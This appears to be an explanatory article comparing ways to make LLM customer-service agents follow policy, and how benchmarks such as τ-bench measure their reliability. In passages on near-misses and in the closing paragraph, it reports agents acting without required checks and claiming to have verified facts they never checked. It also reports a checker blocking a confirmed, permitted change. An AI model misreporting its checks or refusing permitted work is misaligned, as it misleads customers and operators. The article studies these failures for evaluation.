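# System prompts and programmed control flow in LLM agents: what each makes reliable

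## How text and code steer an LLM agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a system that uses an LLM to do tasks outside the conversation, such as looking up a customer, editing a program or changing a flight. Organisations that deploy agents have a policy that sets out what the agent may do and which steps must come first. A developer can write the policy into the system prompt, the text before the conversation that gives the model its role, rules and procedures. Or the developer can write ordinary code around the model to run the steps, check the actions the model proposes, or track progress through the procedure. People who build agents disagree about which rules belong in text and which in code. The disagreement is mostly about reliability, because an agent that changes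 bookings for thousands of customers has to get the procedure right nearly every time, and text and code fail in different ways.

### The agent loop

An LLM "can only produce text" (Weber, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, 2026), so a surrounding program has to carry out any actions the text specifies. The program runs in a cycle called the agent loop. For an airline's customer-service agent, the loop works as follows.

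1. The program assembles the input: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far, with the results of earlier tool calls.
2. The model generates an output. This is either a message to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments.
3. The program parses the output. It sends a message on to the customer and waits for the reply; for a tool call, it runs the function.
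4. The program adds the reply or the result to the conversation and starts again.

*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) describes a system for working on large codebases. Its loop ends when the model's output contains no further action, or when it reaches a cap on the number of passes. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with the open-source OpenCode and a small research prototype named Ark. All three run the same plain `while` loop, and the model picks the next tool at every pass. The model's text therefore determines almost all of the control flow, meaning the order in which steps run, including branches, retries and the stopping point.

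Only the generation step involves chance. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token, then repeats this for the next. The other steps are ordinary code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, makes this division explicit. Each database tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect, while one model generates the agent's outputs and another generates the customer's replies.

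An LLM agent's choice of tool, its arguments, whether it asks for confirmation first and when it stops are all sampled from the model. An instruction in the system prompt changes the probabilities of these choices, sometimes by a lot. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy from the system prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The rate for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so the policy had hardly been steering it. Even when a model follows its instructions closely, a tool call that the prompt forbids is still a possible output.

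### What temperature zero does

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a sampling parameter called temperature, T. A token with score z_i gets probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), so a lower T shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero the software always takes that token, but this does not necessarily make the agent behave like a program.

In practice, an LLM's output still varies at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one prompt about Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The completions differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size affects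 the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, which is enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. After the researchers rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower.

Even with that repair, an instruction would not be guaranteed to hold. Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output, but a rule such as "Never change a basic economy flight" has to hold for every input, including requests in wordings that nobody tested. If the highest-scoring output for some conversation is the forbidden call, a perfectly repeatable model will make that call every time the conversation recurs. Customers also do not repeat each other word for word. Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature zero and the simulated customers at temperature one.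 GPT-4o's chance of solving a retail task was about 61% on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

A rule holds on every input only if code enforces it on every path to the action. Even then, the rule is only as reliable as the information the code reads.

### One request in four forms

When a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking to another flight, the agent must identify the customer, fetch the booking, check that the fare allows changes, obtain confirmation, and only then make the change. This example comes from the airline policy in *τ-bench*, which forbids flight changes on basic economy fares and requires an explicit yes before any update. The benchmark's tools enforce some of its rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The fare rule exists only in the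 policy text, which includes a warning that the booking system does not check it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, still gives agents an airline policy with the same core rules as their system prompt.

The sketches below leave out payment and seat availability. For each one, we consider what happens if the model makes the mistake of emitting the change call right after fetching the booking, without asking the customer.

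As prompt text, the procedure might read:

```text
You help customers change flights. Follow these steps in order.
1. Ask for the customer's user ID and look it up.
2. Ask for the reservation ID and fetch the booking.
3. Check the fare. If it is basic economy, refuse to change the flights.
4. List the new flights and ask for an explicit "yes".
5. Only after the customer says yes, call update_reservation_flights.
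```

This is an in-prompt procedure. At every turn, the model works out where it is in the list and what comes next, so the developer needs no extra code to handle a customer who gives both IDs at once or breaks off to ask about baggage. If the model outputs the change call too early, the loop runs it and the booking changes.

As a program that runs the steps:

```python
user    = get_user_details(extract_id(ask("What is your user ID?")))
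booking = get_reservation_details(extract_id(ask("Which reservation?")))
if booking.user_id != user.id:
    stop("That reservation is not on your account.")
if booking.cabin == "basic_economy":
    stop("This fare does not allow flight changes.")
flights = choose_flights(booking, ask("Which flight would you prefer?"))
if ask(summary(flights) + " Type yes to confirm.") != "yes":
    stop("I have not changed anything.")
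update_reservation_flights(booking.id, flights)
```

Here `ask` sends a message and waits for the answer. The program calls the model only in `extract_id`, which pulls an identifier out of the customer's sentence, and `choose_flights`, which matches the customer's wishes to flights on sale. In such a program-run workflow, the early change call cannot happen, because the model has no access to the change tool and the last line runs only after the lines above it. The model can still pick the wrong flight in `choose_flights`, and a customer who types "yes please" gets no change.

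As an action guard, the code leaves the conversation to the model and runs only when the model proposes the change:

```python
def check_update_reservation_flights(call, facts):
    booking = facts.bookings.get(call.reservation_id)
    if facts.user_id is None:
        return block("Identify the customer first.")
    if booking is None:
        return block("Fetch the booking first.")
    if booking.cabin == "basic_economy" and call.flights != booking.flights:
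        return block("This fare does not allow flight changes.")
    if not facts.confirmed(call):
        return block("List the change and get a yes first.")
    return allow
```

The check now rejects the early call, and the model can ask the customer and try again. The check's reliability depends on where `facts` comes from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) fills this record only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the model cannot pass the check by writing that the customer agreed. ToolGuard, an earlier system, generates Python checks from a policy document, but according to *PolicyGuard* (2026) those checks receive no chat history, so they cannot test whether the customer confirmed.

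The fare test shows how easily a guard can go wrong. The *τ-bench* policy lets basic economy customers change cabin as long as they keep their flights, and the benchmark uses the same tool for cabin and flight changes. A guard that blocked every call to that tool on a basic economy booking would also block permitted cabin changes, which is why the condition needs its second half. Yu and colleagues met a worse case when they had a model translate policies into rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the lookups that perform the authentication.

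A workflow tracker, finally, sits beside a freely conversing model and keeps a record such as this one:

```text
Procedure:  identify > fetch booking > check fare > confirm > change
Position:   confirm
Evidence:   user profile found; booking fetched; cabin is economy
Unmet:      no yes from the customer for the new flights
Guidance:   list the new flights and ask for a yes;
            do not call update_reservation_flights yet
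```

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) builds a tracker of this kind. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, receives the policy, a graph of the procedure, the conversation and the saved record. It follows the graph from the last recorded position and stops at the first step whose condition the conversation does not meet. A tool result must confirm eligibility, but the customer's words are enough for consent. Code then saves the new position and sends the guidance to the agent as a message.

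With this tracker, the program removes the early change call before it runs and calls the verifier again. It does this only once per customer message, so if the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the repeated call runs. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the version they tested as advisory. The record also mixes text and code, because code stores the position but a model judges whether a step is complete.

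### Two designs called orchestration

In the program above, ordinary code tests a value at every branch. A developer who wants "yes please" to count could replace the last test with a model call:

```python
branch = model_choose(conversation,
                      ["confirmed", "declined", "wants another flight"])
```

The code still defines the graph of steps, but the change now goes through whenever the model outputs "confirmed", whether or not that output is correct. A design in which model calls choose the branches is an LLM-routed workflow. One workflow can use both kinds of branch, so code can still compare the fare with a database field while a model interprets the customer's reply. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, allows both kinds of transition in one framework.

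People use "orchestration" both for systems in which an LLM chooses the next step and for programs that branch on coded tests, which causes confusion when studies disagree. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, test a system built with LangGraph, a framework for writing agents as graphs. At each step their program inserts that step's instructions into the system prompt, and at each decision point an extra model call chooses the next step. Their system is therefore LLM-routed, and its results are not direct evidence about programs that branch on coded tests.

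*LLM-as-Code* (2026) also argues against orchestration, but it uses "LLM-as-Orchestrator" to mean a model that runs its own loop, which is close to the design that Dennis and colleagues recommend. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), on translating old business software, distinguishes the two kinds of orchestration in its title.

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Simon Willison, a software developer, welcomed the post that month in a note with the same title. He had complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their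 definition, whereas the post defined the term and used it consistently.

By these definitions, the airline agent with its procedure in the prompt is an agent, and the step-by-step program is a workflow. The LLM-routed version is also a workflow, since Anthropic lists routing among its workflows whether a language model or a conventional classifier does the sorting. The definitions separate fixed paths from open-ended ones, so a workflow can include sampled decisions as well as coded ones. A guard or tracker is neither an agent nor a workflow, because the thing it surrounds is still an agent. Weber similarly treats supervising components as additions that fit any architecture, and notes that the field's terminology has not yet converged.

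Each of the four designs has recent defenders. Dennis and colleagues argue that a leading model with the entire procedure in its system prompt handles procedural conversations better than the same model under an external controller. According to *LLM-as-Code*, code should handle sequencing, branching, looping and stopping, and the model should do only the steps that need judgment. Yu and colleagues would let the model converse freely and have deterministic code allow or block each tool call. Kang and colleagues argue that a check made when the agent acts misses procedural errors from earlier in the conversation, so a separate component should follow the whole procedure and tell the agent which step is due.

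## How reliability is measured

Defenders of all four designs cite success rates, but they do not all count the same thing. An airline that tests its agent on a few hundred flight-change requests could report any of four figures:

- average success: the share of runs that end in the required final state
- success on every repeat: the share of tasks that the agent gets right every time it tries them
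- process compliance: the share of runs that take the required steps in the required order, whatever the outcome
- the rate of forbidden actions: how often the agent does something the policy rules out, such as moving a basic economy booking to another flight

A change to an agent can lower its average success rate while raising the share of tasks it solves on every attempt. Kang and colleagues ran GPT 5.4 on 50 airline tasks, four times each, with and without the code checks that ToolGuard generates. With the checks, average success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, but the share of tasks solved all four times rose from 46% to 52%, a gain of only three tasks.

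### Success on every repeat

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. To estimate it, researchers run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and compute

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then average over the tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

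If a task succeeds in three of four runs (c = 3, n = 4), the runs form C(4, 2) = 6 pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of those contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 50%. For k = 3 it is 1/4, or 25%. For k = 4 it is zero, since the only group of four includes the failure. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 56% for k = 2, but this method overestimates on average because c/n varies by chance between experiments, which makes the mean of its square higher than the square of its mean.

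Researchers who study code generation often instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same task, pass@2 is 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever attempt works, but not an airline customer, who gets only one attempt.

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would succeed in all four attempts at a task about 66% of the time (0.9^4), and in all eight attempts about 43% of the time (0.9^8). Real agents do not have the same chance on every task. An agent that always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^k would stay at 90% for any k. The results Kang and colleagues report for GPT 5.4 with no checks or tracker lie between these extremes. The table's last column shows the average success rate raised to the fourth power, which is what pass^4 would be if all tasks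 were equally hard.

| Domain | Average success | pass^4 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, so a developer can look for what those tasks have in common. But in each domain a good part of the average comes from tasks that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others. One successful test of such a task is weak evidence that the agent will succeed for the next customer.

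### τ-bench and its successors

Most of the figures in this debate come from τ-bench or a later version of it. The original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task includes instructions for a simulated customer, which the agent never sees, and the database changes that a correct run makes. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both savings. Whatever steps it takes, the agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it would after returning the bottle alone and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

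This scoring is fast and needs no judge, provided that each task has exactly one correct result. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. But the score mixes several abilities. They attributed 55% of the 36 failed GPT-4o retail runs they examined to wrong arguments or wrong information, such as choosing the wrong lamp from the inventory, and only 25% to wrong decisions about what the rules required. An agent's success rate may therefore rise because it gets better at arithmetic or product search, even if it follows policy no better than before.

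*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both domains and added a third, telecom, in which the customer also has tools. The simulated customer holds a mock phone and can switch off airplane mode or restart the device, while the agent can change only the account, so the agent has to talk the customer through part of the repair. A program combines small faults into 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A run passes if the final state passes tests, such as whether the phone has service. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points when it had to work through a customer instead of operating all the tools itself.

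Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. HAL also scores agents on the remaining 26 tasks, the clean set. The top nine agents in its robustness ranking score 32% to 59% on the original set, and the top nine on the clean set score 45% to 83%. The two groups may not contain the same agents, but faulty tasks can clearly make agents look much less capable than they are, so older airline scores deserve caution.

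In March 2026, Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released τ³-bench. According to Sierra's announcement, the release corrects all three existing domains, with many of the corrections coming from outside audits such as Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified. It also adds a voice version and a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant policy among 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and success rose only to 40% when the researchers supplied the exact documents needed. The text version now has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page.

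Leading models score close to the maximum on the older domains. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* table with 99.3%, while GPT-5.4 scored 98.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 also led the *Tau2 Retail* table, with 91.9%. However, Kang and colleagues measured only 38.4% for GPT-5.4 in telecom. The 60-point gap most likely comes from differences in the set-up, such as the reasoning settings, the prompt, the model that plays the customer or the version of the tasks. A telecom score alone is therefore weak evidence about a model, and a comparison of two designs is informative only if both ran in the same set-up.

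### Benchmarks built around procedures

Much of the τ-bench airline policy consists of separate rules about fares, bags and refunds. Three other benchmarks, two with nearly the same name, test whether an agent can follow a procedure, which businesses often call a standard operating procedure (SOP).

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,811 tasks based on ten industrial procedures, such as registering patients, inspecting aircraft and classifying dangerous goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. The researchers then complicated some procedures by adding irrelevant background, outdated alternatives and tools that looked useful but were not needed. The longest procedure, for video annotation, is about 4,500 tokens long and comes with 26 tools. Agents using ordinary tool calls completed 27% of tasks on average, and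 agents prompted to write out their reasoning before each action completed 48%. When the list of tools was much longer than the task needed, the agents called a wrong tool nearly every time. These results are from mid-2025, and several newer generations of models have since replaced the ones tested.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark later renamed SOPBench, without a hyphen. The benchmark states each rule twice, once in plain language for the agent's prompt and once as code used as the answer key. Its 663 tasks cover a bank, a motor vehicle department, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. To book a driving test, for example, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. A model generates the test cases by varying which conditions hold, so that one user is too young and another asks for an unavailable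 slot.

In SOPBench, a run passes only if it meets three conditions: the agent never acted while a rule was unmet, the final database matches the one the code produces, and every action came after the checks it depends on. An agent that books the test for a 17-year-old without looking up their age fails, even though the booking is correct. SOPBench can combine process compliance and outcome success in one score because every required check is a tool call that leaves a record. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92%, but Li and colleagues ran it only on the healthcare tasks.

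FlowBench (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the planning step. According to Barres and colleagues, the benchmark puts the workflow in the agent's prompt as ordinary prose, pseudocode or a flowchart. This makes it the closest of the three to a direct test of the in-prompt procedure. Its main finding, as Kang and colleagues summarize it, was that even strong models had trouble following the supplied workflows reliably.

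### Right result, skipped check

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a run can pass τ-bench and still break the policy, for instance if the agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often agents reach the right result without making a required check. In one of their examples, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says she made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, but the final database is correct because the customer told the truth.

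The method looks for such cases in the trace, the ordered record of one run's messages, tool calls and results. It examines each mutating call, a tool call that changes something outside the conversation.

1. For each mutating call in the trace, a program runs ToolGuard's check for that tool with the same arguments.
2. Whenever the check looks up a fact, such as the booking date, the program searches the earlier part of the trace for a tool result that already contained it. A result from a different tool counts, but the customer's word does not.
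3. If the fact is missing and the run still ended in the correct state, the program records a near-miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, four times each. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a mutating call. Those runs include some that ended in the wrong state, so the share among successful runs is higher. GPT5-chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations, at 12%, and would rank first on that measure alone, but it acted without checking most often, with 17 near-misses in 98 runs.

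The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choice of tools and could be quite different with another set. Agents most often skipped `get_flight_status`, which confirms that a flight is open for booking and is one of two lookup tools the researchers added to the benchmark. Other near-misses are harder to attribute to the set-up. For example, some agents charged the payment method recorded in the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's profile.

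How much a near-miss matters depends on whether customers tell the truth. Skipping the lookup does no harm if they all do, but it leads to improper refunds if some have learned that the agent believes what they say.

Final-state scores can also miss forbidden actions that the agent attempts. *PolicyGuard*, which uses a second model to approve or block calls that change data, reports two such cases found by manually reviewing passing runs. In one, the agent claimed that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The checking model approved the call based on this claim, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low. The database never changed, so the task received full marks in all four trials. If the booking system had not checked the balance, the change would have gone through.

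Counting forbidden actions requires reviewing the traces. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) used human reviewers to label every run. With no rules in the prompt, the models committed violations in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. After the researchers added general rules but withheld the facts needed to apply them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed 15 violations and GPT-5.4 nano 51. The study also included 60 safe cases, on which the models made two to eight errors.

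An agent can avoid forbidden actions by refusing every request, so evaluations should also report its success rate on permitted requests. In one permitted task, *PolicyGuard*'s checking model blocked a booking change after the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment." Without the checker, the same agent passed that task in all four trials.

Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key to compare the database with. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78% of the failures on the τ²-bench airline tasks it studied were silent, meaning the database was wrong but the operator would have seen a clean transcript and a successful final reply. To find these errors in live use, airlines have to inspect the agent's steps. Sharma, Barke and Zorn automate part of this in *Willful Disobedience* with AgentPex, which uses AI to extract rules from an agent's prompt and check traces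 against them. Kang and colleagues audited telecom traces for compliance with the workflow and had the audit independently validated.

A measure of process compliance has to cover the whole run, because checking each step separately can miss violations. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break a policy even though every step passes its own check. For instance, an agent that may refund up to $500 without approval could issue three $400 refunds for the same complaint.

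### Simulated customers and model judges

The model that plays the customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer, and the reviewers found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The telecom customer made fewer errors because its tools and the state of the phone limit what it can do.

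These errors affect pass^k the most. If the simulated customer causes 13% of airline conversations to fail, and its errors are random, a perfect agent would pass all four repeats on only about 57% of tasks (0.87^4). Kang et al. and Rabinovich et al. also used GPT-4.1 as the customer, so it probably caused some of the failures they report. The errors affect comparisons between two designs less, as long as both are tested with the same simulated customer. However, a design that asks more questions gives the customer more chances to make a mistake.

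Researchers can't check qualities such as the clarity of an explanation against a database, so they often ask a model to grade the conversation. This judge may give higher grades to text from its own model family, which would bias comparisons between replies from different models. Researchers can test for this by regrading the same conversations with a judge from another family, and Dennis and colleagues replicated the judging in their study.

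The choice of model also matters when the model writes the grading code instead of giving the grade. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to search traces for near-misses, and compared the results with about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The hand labels gave a near-miss rate of 7% for both agents tested. Code by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly, while code by GPT5.1-Codex gave 17% for one agent and 20% for the other, because it often failed to detect lookups that the agent had made. The hand labels were the researchers' only way to tell which program was right, and they used the Claude code for their main results.

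### Small samples and the rule of three

With only 50 airline tasks, scores have wide margins of error. An agent that solves 23 of them on all four attempts has a pass^4 of 46%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. On HAL's clean set of 26 tasks, the margin for a score near 50% is about 19 points. Repeating the tasks more times improves the estimate for each one but doesn't add new kinds of request. Running two designs on the same tasks makes the comparison between them more precise, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

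The samples are even smaller for tasks in which the agent must refuse. Kang and colleagues had 24 such tasks in airline and seven in retail. On the retail tasks, they report a pass^4 of 85.7%, or six out of seven, for each of the plain agent, *PolicyGuard* and their own tracker. Seven tasks are too few to show whether any of the three is safer than the others.

A result of zero violations is also weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence, which for large n is

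p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes n test runs with no violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such runs, the rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an airline handling 100,000 requests would see about 1,000 violations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no violation.

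The runs must also be independent, and repeats of one task are not independent samples of what customers ask for. In tests by Kang and colleagues, *PolicyGuard* with GPT 5.4 as the agent passed all 24 airline refusal tasks four times each. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% if these count as 96 independent runs, but about 12% if they count as 24 distinct situations.

Either bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. If all 300 test customers gave their fare class correctly, the clean result doesn't measure how often the agent would change a flight for a customer who lied about their fare class.

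## The case for putting the whole procedure in the system prompt

Putting the whole procedure in the prompt takes the least code of the four designs. *Orchestrating Agents*, a tutorial OpenAI published in October 2024, gives a customer-service agent four instructions: ask about the problem, propose a fix, offer a refund only if the fix does not satisfy the customer, and, if the customer accepts, look up the item and issue the refund. OpenAI calls such a list, together with its tools, a routine. The list contains conditions, but the only code is the tools and an ordinary agent loop. According to the tutorial, models handle small and medium-sized routines "quite robustly", and their "soft" adherence to the steps is an advantage because it keeps the conversation from getting stuck in dead ends.

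Suppose an airline customer has picked a new flight and the agent has asked her to confirm it, but she replies that she would rather travel a day later if that is cheaper. The step-by-step program sketched earlier accepts only "yes" at that point and stops on anything else, so its developer would have to add a branch for new dates. A model with the whole procedure in its input can list flights again and then return to the confirmation without that extra branch.

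A procedure in the system prompt may also be easier to maintain. Strands is an open-source agent toolkit from Amazon Web Services. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* says that defining a workflow in code gives a developer the most control, but that changing the workflow takes a lot of programming. It proposes writing the procedure in markdown, a plain-text format, instead. The developer can then pass the procedure to the agent as its system prompt, as Strands Agents show in their package's instructions.

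Dennis and colleagues go further and argue that an external orchestrator makes a strong model perform worse. They say that a model given instructions one step at a time writes replies that make sense for that step but lose track of the conversation. Each extra call to choose a branch also adds a chance of choosing wrongly. They concede that earlier models may have needed such a controller.

### One model in two set-ups

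Their April 2026 experiment is the most direct test of this argument. They wrote three procedures as graphs, in which each node is a turn by the agent or the customer and each edge can carry a condition. The conversation can branch at some agent nodes, which they call decision hubs. The procedures for travel booking and for technical support for Zoom, the video-call software, have 14 nodes and three hubs each. The insurance claims procedure has 55 nodes and six hubs, and runs from the first report of a loss through coverage and settlement to follow-up.

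Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent in both arms. In the in-prompt arm, the system prompt contained the entire graph as numbered steps, and told the model to work out from the conversation which step it was at. In that notation, the fare check of the flight-change procedure might read:

```text
Step 5: CHECK_FARE [AGENT, DECISION POINT]
  Look at the cabin in the booking you fetched.
  Routes:
  - "no_changes_allowed": go to Step 9 (explain and close)
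  - "changes_allowed": go to Step 6 (list new flights)
```

The other arm was the LLM-routed LangGraph program introduced earlier, which gave the model only the current node's instructions. Claude Sonnet also simulated the customers, without access to the graph. Their budgets, moods and ways of speaking varied by scenario.

Each system handled 200 conversations per domain, for a total of 1,200. Claude Sonnet then scored each conversation without being told which system had produced it. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered task success (whether the agent followed the procedure through to a clear end), accuracy with the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes and ambiguity, and naturalness. Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

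| Domain | Nodes | Failures, in-prompt | Failures, orchestrated | Consistency, in-prompt | Consistency, orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% | 4.96 | 4.32 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% | 4.99 | 4.55 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% | 4.83 | 4.39 |

The in-prompt arm had the higher average on all five criteria in all three domains. Its averages ranged from 4.53 to 5.00, and those of the orchestrated arm from 4.17 to 4.84. The differences in failure rates are unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 conversations per arm, they were 12.5 percentage points for travel (with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points), 8.5 for Zoom (about 4) and 12 for insurance (about 6).

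Both arms failed less often on the 55-node insurance procedure than on the 14-node travel one, so graph size was not the main source of difficulty here. Even the insurance procedure takes up only about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the experiment provides little evidence about a 100-page policy manual.

To check for bias towards Claude's own style, Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again with the same instructions. The in-prompt arm did significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the orchestrated arm in none. The in-prompt arm kept its advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency in every domain, but the gap in naturalness largely disappeared. Claude had given the in-prompt arm 5.00 for naturalness in each domain, while GPT-4.1 gave both arms about 4.0. GPT-4.1's scores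 also showed no significant difference in how the two arms handled changes and ambiguity in the Zoom and insurance conversations.

The failure rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 gave the orchestrated travel conversations an average of 4.69 out of 5 for task success. A failed conversation scores at least two points below the maximum, so an average shortfall of 0.31 means that at most about 16% of them failed by GPT-4.1's scoring, compared with 24% by Claude's. The same calculation gives at most 6% for the in-prompt conversations, compared with 11.5% by Claude's scoring. The in-prompt design did better in travel under both judges, but both designs had lower failure rates under GPT-4.1.

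### How an orchestrated conversation goes wrong

In one of the insurance scenarios, David Garcia has hit a deer and has about $4,000 of damage to his car. The orchestrated agent verifies his identity, records what happened and explains that he does not need a police report. David says he wants to use his own repair shop and asks how long the process usually takes. The agent gives him a timeline, but the program then moves to a node for determining coverage, where the agent asks for information he has already provided. The conversation repeats itself and never reaches a settlement, and Claude gave it 2 for task success. When the agent's model had the whole procedure in its prompt instead, it took the claim through all five phases and scored 5.

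Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of error that the orchestrator adds. The routing call can misread the conversation, so the program takes a default branch. Two conditions can be true at once, as could happen with a message like David's that states a preference and asks a question. And a node's instructions can conflict with what the customer has already said.

Such errors last because the program stores its position in the procedure. If a routing call puts a claim in the wrong category at the start, the agent asks the wrong questions and then assesses the wrong coverage. A model with the whole procedure in its prompt works out its position again at every turn, so it can correct a wrong inference at the next turn.

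Even fairly reliable routing calls can cause this much trouble. The orchestrated insurance conversations averaged 17.3 model calls and about 13 agent messages, which leaves roughly four calls for routing. If each were right 95% of the time, nearly one conversation in five would take a wrong branch somewhere (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%).

The paper's other two sample conversations are weaker evidence for this explanation. In the Zoom pair, a customer's microphone doesn't work, and both agents suggest checking whether the browser has permission to use it. In the in-prompt conversation, the simulated customer finds that it doesn't and grants permission, which fixes the problem. In the orchestrated one, the customer replies that the browser already has permission, so the agent has to keep looking. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for missing the cause, but the two customers' problems had different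 causes.

In the travel pair, the orchestrated agent treats a €2,600 budget as covering the whole group of four until the customer objects that it was per person. Dennis and colleagues say the agent lost this information between nodes, but in the excerpt they print, the customer had not previously said the budget was per person. These examples do not affect the failure counts, but they make it less certain how many failures came from the architecture's handling of context.

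### What the comparison can support

The orchestrated arm used extra calls to choose branches and also withheld the rest of the procedure from the model. Either difference from the in-prompt arm could have caused the extra failures. A third arm could separate the two causes by keeping the routing calls but including the whole procedure in every prompt. If it did as well as the in-prompt arm, the extra failures came from withholding the procedure, and a developer could fix that without giving up the graph.

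LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, would probably emphasise how little of the procedure each node includes. It argues in *How to think about agent frameworks* that the hard part of building a reliable system is making sure the model has the right context at each step. By that standard, a node that leaves out most of the procedure may be a poor use of the framework. Dennis and colleagues reply that they followed LangGraph's standard patterns, and that other frameworks also insert instructions node by node and route with model calls. But they tested only LangGraph, with model calls at every hub, so the routing errors don't show how often a program with coded branches would fail.

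Neither arm had tools that could change anything outside the conversation. In the in-prompt version of David's claim, he gives his name and a policy number, and the agent tells him that it has confirmed his information and that he has Premium cover, although there was no policy database to check. Claude still gave the conversation full marks for task success. An airline would count it as a serious error if its agent told a customer that it had checked her fare when it had not, and then changed the booking.

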